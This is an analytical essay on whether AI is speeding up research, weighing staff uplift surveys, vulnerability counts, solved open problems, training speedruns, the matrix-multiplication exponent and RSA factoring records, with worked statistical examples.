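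Anthropic had already used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, but to argue that AI could not yet do the work alone. The company concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that the overall argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

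The complaint about sample size applies less to a poll of 130 people, but people can mean very different things by "four times as much output". Earlier staff estimates of the gain from Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed on a podcast that the total speed-up from coding models was perhaps 15–20%. He and the staff could all be giving honest estimates of different quantities.

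Redwood Research tries to pin the question down with serial labour acceleration, its name for labour uplift. At the right number, a company would be indifferent between its present situation and having staff who do everything that much faster, including meetings and thinking, but without AI. Redwood contrasts this measure with three other things that people might have in mind:

- Parallel labour acceleration asks how many times larger the company's staff would have to be, without AI, to do equally well. A given number here is worth much less.
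- Current work acceleration asks how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- The fraction of work done by AI includes measures such as Claude's share of merged code, and is hard to convert into any of the others.

Suppose a researcher uses AI to do in 40 hours what would have taken 160 hours by hand, a current work acceleration of four. If the tasks that would have taken 100 of those 160 hours produced tools of almost no value, the researcher would do about as well with 60 hours of unaided work, so labour uplift is only 1.5. Anthropic's poll tried to account for this by asking about the kinds of projects people would have worked on even without AI, though the company says many respondents may not have thought carefully about such subtleties.

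In April 2026 Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that the labour uplift at Anthropic was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. It thought well-informed employees would give an estimate closer to 1.5 than to 4. It also wanted surveys to focus on people who understand the definitions and have thought about forecasting, even if they are not a representative sample. If Redwood came to believe that the uplift was really fourfold, its median forecast for AI that can fully automate coding would move from about four years away to about 1.3 years away.

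### Google DeepMind's steady index

Most of Anthropic's figures in this section measure how much work gets done. Google DeepMind has published similar figures alongside an assessment of how fast its models were improving. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the model's documentation lists Google DeepMind's warning levels for both automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

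About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, but how much this limits AI's help depends on what counts as steering. According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, AI completed 91.3% of code changes, and a change counted as autonomous only if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The 88% would therefore include both a change that took three short messages and one that an engineer mostly rewrote.

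Suppose every change used to take the same amount of human time, and the 12% that are now autonomous take none. If the other 88% take as long as before, engineers complete 1.14 times as many changes in the same hours. If the 88% take half as long, engineers complete 2.3 times as many, and if they take a quarter as long, 4.5 times as many. The fact that 88% of changes still involve humans is compatible with all three cases, so it is weak evidence against a large labour uplift.

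The steady index is stronger evidence because it measures the models themselves. If AI had greatly sped up research at Google DeepMind, the company's models should have begun to improve faster, unless something offset the gain, such as limited computing power for experiments or new ideas becoming harder to find. A model released in October also includes research from months earlier, when the AI tools were weaker. So the index is evidence against a large acceleration up to the autumn of 2026, but it doesn't rule out that AI was saving researchers a great deal of time. Anthropic has reported a faster trend in its own models, but the causes of that trend are in dispute.

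Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a more dramatic account weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and enhance their successors. This is much weaker than Good's idea of a machine that designs better machines by itself, and AI could help in this way without progress speeding up. For example, suppose an index gains 10 points every year. If ideas are getting harder to find, researchers without AI might have managed only 6 points this year, with AI supplying the other 4. AI would then be a major factor in the gains, but the index would still be rising at its old rate.

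More frequent releases don't prove faster progress either, since a company that ships four models a year with gains of 5 points each improves no faster than one that ships two with gains of 10. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing a real change since the October report. If so, the index should climb more steeply as Google DeepMind adds newer models to it.

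## Counting software flaws found and open problems solved

A discovery has to add something to public knowledge, whereas a paper or a thousand lines of code written by AI may contain nothing new. For METR's August 2026 survey, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush gathered all the public records of discoveries they could find, to see whether the trend in any of them changed slope around January 2026. They counted discoveries whether or not AI contributed, because AI can raise the total by working alone or by helping people.

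Cunningham and Rush found that software vulnerabilities had risen sharply, mathematics had accelerated somewhat, and algorithmic efficiency showed no clear change. AI agents collected and analysed the data. Cunningham and Rush audited the results but expect that some mistakes remain.

Besides unequal spending on AI and company secrecy, they suggest that the fields may differ because models are better at some kinds of discovery, due to their training or the nature of the task. Some fields may also keep poor records, which would hide an acceleration. Some companies also limit what outsiders can discover with their models. Anthropic, for example, restricts how much Claude Fable 5 helps with developing frontier language models.

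The forecast depends on what explains the gap. If it is spending, other fields could catch up as soon as someone pays for the search. If it is the models' abilities, the gap will last until the models improve. If it is secrecy or poor records, AI research may already have accelerated without any sign in public data.

### Software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a system or disrupt it. A disclosed vulnerability usually receives a CVE number, an identifier in a shared public catalogue. METR compared the CVE counts of four software producers in 2025 with those in the first part of 2026. The fourth column below scales the 2026 counts up to a full year.

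| Software | 2025 | 2026 | Annual pace compared with 2025 | 2026 flaws with an AI credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | 8.3 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | 10.9 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | 2.5 times | 26 |

The credits are a poor guide to how much of the rise AI caused. The records for 14 of cURL's 15 flaws credit someone who works for an AI-security company, but don't show how that person found the flaw. Another nine OpenSSL flaws are credited to people with similar ties. Only 1.3% of Microsoft's flaws carry an AI credit, but finders don't have to mention their tools. In *100.000 CVEs*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck thinks most of the year's flaws were found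 with AI-assisted search, though the catalogue can't confirm this.

The totals have kept rising. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Cornelißen also cites another tracker, CVE.ICU, which had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), written for the security group Cisco Talos, reports that Microsoft's monthly release contained 975 flaws in September and 1,415 in October, up from an average of about 100 before June. The October release alone exceeded METR's total for all of 2025.

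Most of the acceleration came after January. In *CVE trends* (2026), a monthly tally by the security company SOCRadar, the count was 44% higher in April than a year earlier, 116% higher in June and 190% higher in August. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding flaws, appeared in April. Better models could explain the timing, but more spending could explain it equally well, because Anthropic also announced in April that it would donate up to $100 million worth of access to the model for finding and fixing flaws.

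### Search effort, disclosure and severity

The number of flaws found in software depends partly on how hard people look for them. Heaton (2026), in *Counting vulnerabilities tells you almost nothing about risk*, compares the Linux kernel, which has 15,006 recorded vulnerabilities, with FortiOS, a firewall operating system, which has 284. Attackers have used about 0.2% of the Linux vulnerabilities and about 8% of the FortiOS ones. Linux's count is higher partly because it is among the most closely examined software in the world.

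Faster searching can also use up the detectable flaws. Suppose old software contains 10,000 flaws that current methods can detect, and researchers find 1% of the remaining flaws each month, or 100 in the first month. If AI raises the share to 10%, they find 1,000 in the first month, but only about 280 in the thirteenth and fewer than 100 a month within two years. The first month's jump is real, but a forecast that extended it would be far too high.

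Cisco Talos expects something similar, according to Hinton (2026) in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Talos thinks AI is finding known types of flaws more efficiently in decades of old code, but has not found a new type. After researchers recognised the format string flaw as a new type in 2000, discoveries rose until 2005 and then declined. But the stock of flaws need not run out as it does in the example, because developers keep writing new code and more capable models may detect flaws that today's models miss.

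Disclosure practices affect the count too. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), a post by an internet registry, lists several causes of the rise besides AI, including organisations clearing backlogs of unpublished flaws and developers publishing more advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub. More organisations can also issue CVE numbers now. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, cites the size of this effect as its reason for not dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number of recorded ones.

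Researchers have traditionally given companies about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, but some now publish immediately because they assume that if one AI can find a flaw, others can too. Suppose researchers find 100 flaws a month and publish each one three months later. If they start publishing new finds immediately, while the older ones still come out on schedule, the number published doubles to 200 a month for three months and then falls back to 100, even though researchers are still finding 100 a month throughout.

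Publication delays can also hide discoveries. Anthropic said in May that Claude had made 23,019 findings. When Garrity (2026) reviewed the record for VulnCheck in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, only 126 of them had led to published CVEs. By 9 November VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs, about 0.4% of the year's total. The CVE catalogue may contain only a small part of what the company has found, though some of the findings may be duplicates or false alarms.

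Weighting flaws by severity usually makes the acceleration look smaller. METR found that more severe categories had also grown, but generally by less. cURL shows the opposite. Its total rose fourfold, from 9 flaws in 2025 to 36 in 2026, while the number rated above the lowest severity rose sevenfold, from 2 to 14. Only 3 of those 14 are credited to AI, and the other 12 AI-credited flaws have the lowest rating. These numbers are so small that rating a few flaws differently would change the result.

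### Flaws that attackers use

Far fewer flaws have turned up in real attacks. In the first half of 2026, recorded flaws rose by 45% over the previous six months and exploited flaws by 10%, according to Garrity. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly recorded ones fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, so flaws found with AI seem about as useful to attackers as other flaws.

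Some of the gap reflects delay, because attackers may take months or years to use a flaw and someone then has to notice. Garrity's comparison partly corrects for this by counting only flaws attacked within 31 days of publication. That count stayed roughly flat while disclosures rose sharply, with about 200 for flaws published in the first half of 2026, against 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024.

The gap may have narrowed since then. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) reported that exploited flaws were up 13% by the middle of the year. Rosendahl's *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (2026) reported that they were up 37% by the end of September, when recorded flaws were up 105%. Both figures for exploited flaws come from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's list. If both compare the year to date with the same months of 2025, and the 2025 additions to the list were spread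 evenly, then additions in the third quarter alone were about 85% higher than a year earlier.

Google's figures also show faster growth in attacks. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*), a rise of about two-thirds in the annual rate. Google's own estimate of the growth is almost 100%, according to Woollacott (2026), *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. The claim that exploitation has barely risen was reasonable in June but is much weaker now.

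Counts of exploited flaws measure danger better than they measure discovery. Attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and they reuse the same ones against many organisations. If researchers find a serious flaw and the developer fixes it before anyone attacks, the discovery was valuable, but the flaw never reaches the list of exploited flaws. To measure how much AI has sped up vulnerability research, a forecaster should instead compare what models from different dates find when they search the same code with the same budget and severity threshold.

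### Why lists of problems help in mathematics

There are always more conjectures to prove, so a count of proved conjectures can grow almost without limit. METR quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who predicted in August that 2026 would end with at least a million proved conjectures and solved problems. Even a million results could contain less new mathematics than a single major theorem. Counts based on announcements also depend on what companies choose to announce. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The release shows that AI can produce a lot of mathematics, but there is no similar count from 2025 to compare it with.

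A list of open problems written before the results came in avoids these issues. Its author chose the problems for their interest, without knowing which ones AI would solve, and the rate of earlier solutions provides a baseline. The comparison is still imperfect, because problems differ in difficulty and the easier ones tend to be solved first. AI companies may also aim their models at famous lists, so listed problems could be solved faster while research elsewhere continues at its old pace.

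The largest of METR's lists contains problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list online, warns against using it to measure how quickly people solve them. The site records when a problem's status changed, but the solution may have existed for weeks or decades before anyone noticed that it answered Erdős's question. A model that is good at searching old papers could therefore move many problems from "open" to "solved" without proving anything new.

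METR tried to avoid this problem by using the publication year of the paper the site cites for each solution. It found one acceleration in 2024 and another in 2026, when many solutions came from AI. METR can't explain the first, which came well before its January 2026 breakpoint, and it calls the whole series very weak evidence until someone dates the solutions properly.

In April 2026 Bloom also picked the ten Erdős problems he considered most important. In May OpenAI announced that an AI model had resolved one of them, the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom made his selection beforehand, so he didn't choose the problem because AI had solved it. But the list was only a month old, so it provides no earlier rate of solutions for comparison.

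### A Poisson test on Green's list

Ben Green's list of 100 open problems, mostly in number theory and combinatorics, is better suited to a test. It has circulated since 2018, and METR found solutions to 13 of the problems dated between 2019 and 2025, or 1.86 a year. By mid-August 2026, there were three more. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro resolved Problem 44, an OpenAI model answered half of Problem 100, and Ma, Tang and Xu resolved Problem 90, for which METR records no AI credit.

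If solutions arrive independently at a constant average rate, the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution. The expected number for the first seven and a half months of 2026 is

λ = (13 / 7) × (7.5 / 12) ≈ 1.16.

The chance of exactly *k* solutions is e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!, which gives 31% for none, 36% for one and 21% for two, leaving about 11% for three or more. Three solutions are therefore only mildly surprising at the old rate. If half a problem doesn't count, only two remain, and the chance of at least two is 32%.

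The old rate is an estimate from only 13 solutions. We can allow for this by assuming that each of the 16 solutions was equally likely to come at any time in the 7.6 years. The chance that at least three would come in the last seven and a half months is then about 14%.

Choosing the list after seeing the results weakens the evidence much more. METR examined five such lists. If each had an 11% chance of producing such a cluster by luck, and the lists were independent, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.89⁵, or about 45%. A forecaster who noticed the cluster on Green's list before deciding to test it should use a figure closer to 45% than to 11%. Someone who had picked the Open Problems Project, a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, would have reported a slowdown. People solved 13 of those problems by 2010 and only four between then and August 2026, none of them credited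 to AI.

The test also does not show that the rate is unchanged. Even if the true rate had tripled, there would be a 32% chance of fewer than three solutions in so short a time. Three solutions are about 2.7 times as likely under a tripled rate as under the old one, so they slightly favour an acceleration. At the old rate, the chance of five or more solutions in the whole of 2026 would be about 4%.

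### The Clay and Smale lists after August

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems. When METR did its survey, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, and METR judged the list too sparse to show a trend. Two more have been solved since. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of the prime numbers.

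The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers the next day. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to over 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they have not yet learned much from the proof.

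The second method used for Green's list gives a much stronger result here. If each of the three solutions were equally likely to come at any time since 2000, the chance of at least two coming in 2026 would be about one in 300. Allowing for a choice among five lists raises that to about 2%. Forecasts made in advance avoid the problem of choosing a test after the event. Williams reports that a panel of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had put a 10% chance on another Clay problem being solved by the end of the year.

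The mathematician Steve Smale's 1998 list of 18 problems shows a similar pattern, partly because it overlaps with Clay's. By August mathematicians had resolved five. One was the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about which polynomial maps can be reversed, to which Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample in 2026. The Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes, which are on both lists, bring the total to seven. A forecaster who treated the lists as separate evidence would count those two discoveries twice.

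People working without AI may also have been close to a solution. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement, and mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, the problem would have been solved at about this time even without AI. The solution would still count towards a faster rate of discovery, but it would be weaker evidence of how much AI had contributed.

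### How far this bears on AI research

These discoveries are real, and they are strong evidence that AI can do more than rearrange what people already know. But few of them make language models cheaper to train, so they do little to show whether AI research has sped up, let alone whether a speed-up is compounding.

The indirect argument is that the abilities used to find software flaws and solve open problems should also help with AI research. To find a flaw, a model must understand a large body of code, form a guess and test it, which is much of what a research engineer does. Williams notes that proving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimisation that makes models more capable, but says this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

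AI may also reduce the need for scarce experts. Anthropic reported that engineers with no formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working attack the next morning. If AI research worked the same way, a laboratory could expand its research labour by buying computing power instead of hiring. But METR cautions that a simple request can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer.

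These fields differ from AI research most in how easily results can be checked. A proof checker can verify a proof, and an attack can be tried on a test system, but a new training method may need an expensive experiment. If one idea in a hundred is good, finding a good one costs $100 on average when each check costs $1, and $1 million when each check is a $10,000 training run. A model equally good at thinking of ideas in both fields could therefore transform mathematics while adding little to AI research, unless it also learned to tell which ideas were worth testing.

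## Records on fixed targets

Records on fixed targets avoid the differences in difficulty that complicate counts of solved problems. If someone trains the same model to the same standard on the same chips in half the time, the method is twice as fast. Some of these records are also closer to AI research than mathematics or software security is, because they time the training of a small AI model.

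A change of slope in such a series is most informative under six conditions:

- The task and the scoring stay the same, so that a record can't come from an easier test.
- The hardware stays the same. On faster chips, an old method can set a new record.
- Somebody other than the entrant checks each record.
- Records come often enough to reveal a change in their rate.
- There is room left to improve. Close to the best possible result, even excellent researchers gain little.
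- The work resembles the training of AI models, or its results carry over to it.

### Training speedruns

The nanoGPT speedrun comes closest to meeting all six. It is a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s, a type of data-centre chip. The clock stops when the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, falls to 3.28 on a fixed set of web pages. According to the essay *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, entries in the main track may use at most 124 million active parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Entrants publish their code, so other people can rerun it.

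The starting time in May 2024 was 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), a 31-fold speed-up. In June, an AI system from a group called Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to a post on Backlist, a site that collects links from X.

The pace was very uneven. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025, after entrants had applied many known techniques, and then began falling again. The last column below shows how many times the record would halve in a year at each period's pace.

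| Period | Record at start and end | Halvings per year |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 to 3 minutes | 5.9 |
| January to July 2025 | about 3 minutes throughout | about 0 |
| July to October 2025 | 2.9 to 2.3 minutes | 1.3 |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 2.3 to 1.43 minutes | 1.7 |
| March to June 2026 | 86 to 77 seconds | 0.6 |

Progress since mid-2025 looks faster than in the first half of that year but slower than in 2024. In August 2026, METR called the trend unclear and thought it conceivable that entrants' undisclosed use of AI explained the faster progress of late 2025 and early 2026.

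The early records are a poor baseline because entrants were mostly catching up with existing techniques. Techniques they took directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7 in the total speed-up, techniques they adapted for a factor of 3.0, and new inventions for only 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records depended on a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Halving the record time in 2026 may therefore have taken much more original research than halving it in 2024.

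METR counted five records with an AI credit by August. The first four were modest improvements, about as deep as typical human entries from the same months. Each also credited a person, so it is hard to know how much the AI did alone. But one system found that the software had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months.

Some of the results carry over to large models. The competition produced Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training), which the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used. But *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* cautions that the speedrun misses effects that depend on scale. A trick that saves 5% on a tiny model may save nothing on a large one, and a method that helps only at large scale will never set a speedrun record.

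In a similar competition, entrants race to train a model on a single A100 chip to classify correctly 94% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. The company Hiverge used an AI system to cut the record by about 23%, from 2.59 seconds to roughly 2 seconds. Someone later claimed 1.828 seconds with the help of Claude Fable, but by August the claim was not in the official record, and some doubted that it kept to the spirit of the rules. Neither gain is especially large compared with earlier ones in the competition.

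### Chess, optimisation and compression

Stockfish, a free chess engine, has the most precise record. A third party tests every development version in 20,000 games against the same opponent, Stockfish 15, on one machine with one time limit. Results are given in Elo, the chess rating scale, on which a player rated 50 points above an opponent should score about 57%. Stockfish gained about 675 points from 2013 to 2026, or roughly 50 a year.

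Over 20,000 games, luck moves the rating by only about 5 points either way. If progress had doubled to 100 points a year, it would have been visible in the data within months, and METR found no sign of this up to August. The only change credited to AI, in July 2026, made the program 0.6% faster. This is good evidence that AI had not transformed chess programming, but that work is only loosely related to training language models. Developers also need thousands of games to confirm a tiny improvement, so they may have enough ideas but too little computing power to test them.

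The company Gurobi sells software for mixed-integer programming, or optimisation problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. It runs each new release on the same machine and the same problems. The releases from 2022 to 2025 were faster by 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%, a combined speedup of 1.4 times. Gurobi did not credit AI in any of the announcements. But it is measuring its own product, and with only one figure a year, the series could not have shown by August 2026 whether anything changed that year.

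MIPLIB, a public library of similar problems, relies on outsiders to send in better solutions. The biggest waves of submissions arrived in late 2019 and early 2020, and the rate has not risen since. Its maintainers don't label submissions consistently enough to show how many involved AI.

The Hutter Prize rewards people for compressing a fixed one-gigabyte extract of Wikipedia. The score is the combined size of the compressed file and the program that unpacks it. Compression depends on predicting what comes next, so the task has a lot in common with language modelling. But entries must run on a single ordinary processor, without GPUs and within limits on time and memory, which rules out large language models. So although nobody has improved the record since October 2023, that is almost no evidence about the methods AI companies use.

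METR's August finding of no clear acceleration was a fair reading of these series. But only nanoGPT and Stockfish had enough data for a moderate acceleration to show up, and nanoGPT's history is too irregular to be a good baseline.

### The matrix-multiplication exponent

METR also reported no acceleration in a seventh series, the matrix-multiplication exponent, and within two months that reading was badly out of date.

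Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the school method takes about *n*³ operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power of *n* that any method can approach. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The same trick works on larger matrices, because a matrix can be split into quarters and each quarter split again. Each doubling of *n* then multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, which lowers the method's exponent from log₂ 8 = 3 to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.807. ω can't be below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries, and many researchers expected ω to be exactly 2.

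The table below shows selected steps. Its figures up to 2025 come from the history in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026).

| Date | Best upper bound on ω | Fall since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 | |
| 1981 | 2.522 | 0.285 |
| 1990 | 2.375477 | 0.147 |
| 2010 | 2.37369 | 0.0018 |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | 0.0024 |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | 0.00016 |
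| Late September 2026 | below 2.258 | 0.113 |
| 2 October 2026 | 2.25 | 0.008 |

In Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), the computer scientist François Le Gall described the improvements since 1987 as small and extremely difficult to obtain. Between 1990 and 2025, they lowered the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent by a total of 0.0041. METR noted in August that people had proved all of these improvements.

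AI contributed to the next improvement the same month. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, used the laser method, the technique behind every improvement of the previous 40 years. The method turns the search for a better bound into a large numerical optimisation problem. They rewrote this problem so they could solve it with 7 million adjustable numbers instead of 25,000, then used AlphaEvolve to improve their optimisation algorithm. AlphaEvolve accounted for about 40% of the total gain of 0.00016.

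By 6 October, two more records had appeared in the same framework: a public certificate at 2.371169 and Zadeh's own bound of 2.371159. There had now been three records in under two months, compared with about one every two years before. Together the three lowered the exponent by only 0.00018, although a count of records could have suggested a dramatic acceleration.

OpenAI had already overtaken the last of them. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that the company released an AI-generated bound below 2.258 in late September and one of exactly 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. Both bounds came from a different idea, based on how polynomials multiply. The total fall from 2.371 to 2.25 is about 29 times the reduction researchers achieved between 1990 and 2025.

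Mathematicians soon gave their own proofs of the result. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, extended it from the complex numbers to every field, or number system with the usual addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They also showed that OpenAI's argument could not give an exponent below 9/4. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, wrote out an explicit algorithm.

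On 24 November OpenAI proved that no other argument can beat the exponent 9/4 either, so 9/4 is exact. The proof is by contradiction. With an algorithm that beat 9/4, one could repeatedly compress certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until they were smaller than a separately proved minimum. OpenAI has formalised the proof in Lean.

This shows forecasters that a flat series can jump. At the average pace from 1990 to 2025, the exponent would have taken about a thousand years to reach 2.25. The limits of the laser method explain the stall near 2.37 better than the exponent's true value, which Maier suggests is part of the reason. The record of 2.37 was still 0.12 above the true value, so there was plenty left to find. In 2015 Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall proved that even broad generalisations of the laser method could not get below about 2.3078. A long flat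 stretch may therefore reflect the limits of the current method more than what a researcher with a different idea could achieve.

A series can also end because researchers have completely solved the problem. Nobody will ever lower the exponent again, so a forecaster who kept it in an average of several series would be adding zero progress for every later period. It is better to note the date of the solution and drop the series.

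The jump, though large, does not reduce the compute needed to train AI. The exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices become extremely large, and Maier points out that the result would not change practical computing. A 3% gain on nanoGPT therefore meets the condition about relevance to training far better.

### The RSA factoring records

The factoring records of September 2026 came about quite differently. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, as a challenge to anyone who could find the primes. RSA encryption relies on this being hard. In 2020 a team factored RSA-250, which has 250 decimal digits or 829 bits, after several months of work on tens of thousands of computers, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*

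The record then stood for six years before it was broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits, on 3 September. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists the two primes, which anyone can check by multiplying them.

Lu's project used the general number field sieve, the standard method, and an existing open-source program rather than a new algorithm, according to *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo's summary of Lu's technical account. Cognition's Devin agents helped move the slow parts onto GPUs, tune the settings and organise the runs. The computation took roughly two weeks and about 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000. Lu estimates that sieving, the most expensive stage, cost a tenth of what it would have with the best method publicly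 known before.

Weis did much the same with Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software for GPUs and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) adds that the job used idle GPUs.

Rough arithmetic suggests that the two records represent one advance, and that most of the second came from using more computing power on the approach behind the first. By the usual formula for the sieve's running time, an 896-bit number takes about 2.6 times as much work as an 862-bit one. Lu used 4,900 GPU-days, or 13.4 GPU-years, so at the same efficiency the larger number should have taken about 35 GPU-years. Weis needed about 30, though the GPUs may have been of different types.

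The series is scored in bits, with no limit on hardware or spending, so a bigger budget is enough to set a record. A better score would be the cost of factoring a number of fixed size. By that measure, a tenfold saving on the main stage is a large gain. Porting software to GPUs and tuning it is also close to what engineers do to speed up AI training. But this factoring software had plenty of room for improvement on GPUs, whereas AI companies have been tuning their training code for GPUs for years, so a tenfold gain in factoring doesn't imply a similar gain in AI training.

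The case also shows that early reports can be wrong about whether people used AI. Scientific American first wrote that Lu had seemingly managed without it, partly because Lu credited "good old paper and pencil". Lu's account of the Devin agents came out six days after the factors.

### Records from more attempts

If computing power is idle and AI agents are cheap, people can make far more attempts at a record. More attempts produce more records even if the attempts don't get any better.

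Suppose people make *n* independent attempts at a target, and the quality of the attempts doesn't change over time. The fifth attempt is a record if it is the best of the first five. Each of the five is equally likely to be the best, so the chance is 1/5. In the same way, the *k*th attempt is a record with probability 1/*k*. The expected number of records, counting the first attempt as one, is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* ≈ ln *n* + 0.58.

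This gives about 5.2 records for 100 attempts and 9.8 for 10,000. Each doubling of the total number of attempts adds about 0.7 records (ln 2). If the total doubles every year, about 0.7 records will arrive each year, and if it doubles every quarter, about 2.8 will. A forecaster who saw the rate go from 0.7 to 2.8 might conclude that research had become four times as fast, when the only change was that the number of attempts was growing faster.

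More attempts can also make the record itself improve faster. For example, if the quality of attempts follows an exponential distribution, each new record beats the last by the same amount on average. If the number of attempts goes from doubling every year to doubling every quarter, the trend line becomes four times as steep. Measuring the slope instead of counting records therefore doesn't separate faster research from more attempts.

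Doubling total attempts every quarter means a 16-fold increase every year. If the number of attempts per year stays the same instead, records become rarer, because each one has to beat a longer history. After ten years of equal effort, the eleventh year brings an average of only ln 1.1, or about 0.1 records. Even a constant rate of records therefore requires either rapidly growing effort or better attempts.

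The formula can't explain nanoGPT's 77 records, because it would take about 10³³ independent attempts of unchanging quality to produce that many. Each entrant instead starts from the latest record and tries to improve it. If 1% of attempts succeed, 1,000 attempts a month produce 10 records and 2,000 produce 20. The number of attempts then has an even stronger effect, at least until the easy improvements run out.

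OpenAI's reduction of the bound on the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.25 could not have come from more attempts with the laser method, because researchers had already proved that the method and its generalisations could not get below about 2.3078. Proven limits like this are rare, but where one exists, a result that beats it is evidence of a new idea rather than a larger search.

Records that come from making more attempts are still real gains, because the model trains in fewer seconds and anyone can use the code. If AI labour makes attempts easier, that also speeds up research, though only while there is computing power to run them. But these records don't show that the AI or the people have become better researchers, which a compounding speed-up would need once the growth in attempts slowed.

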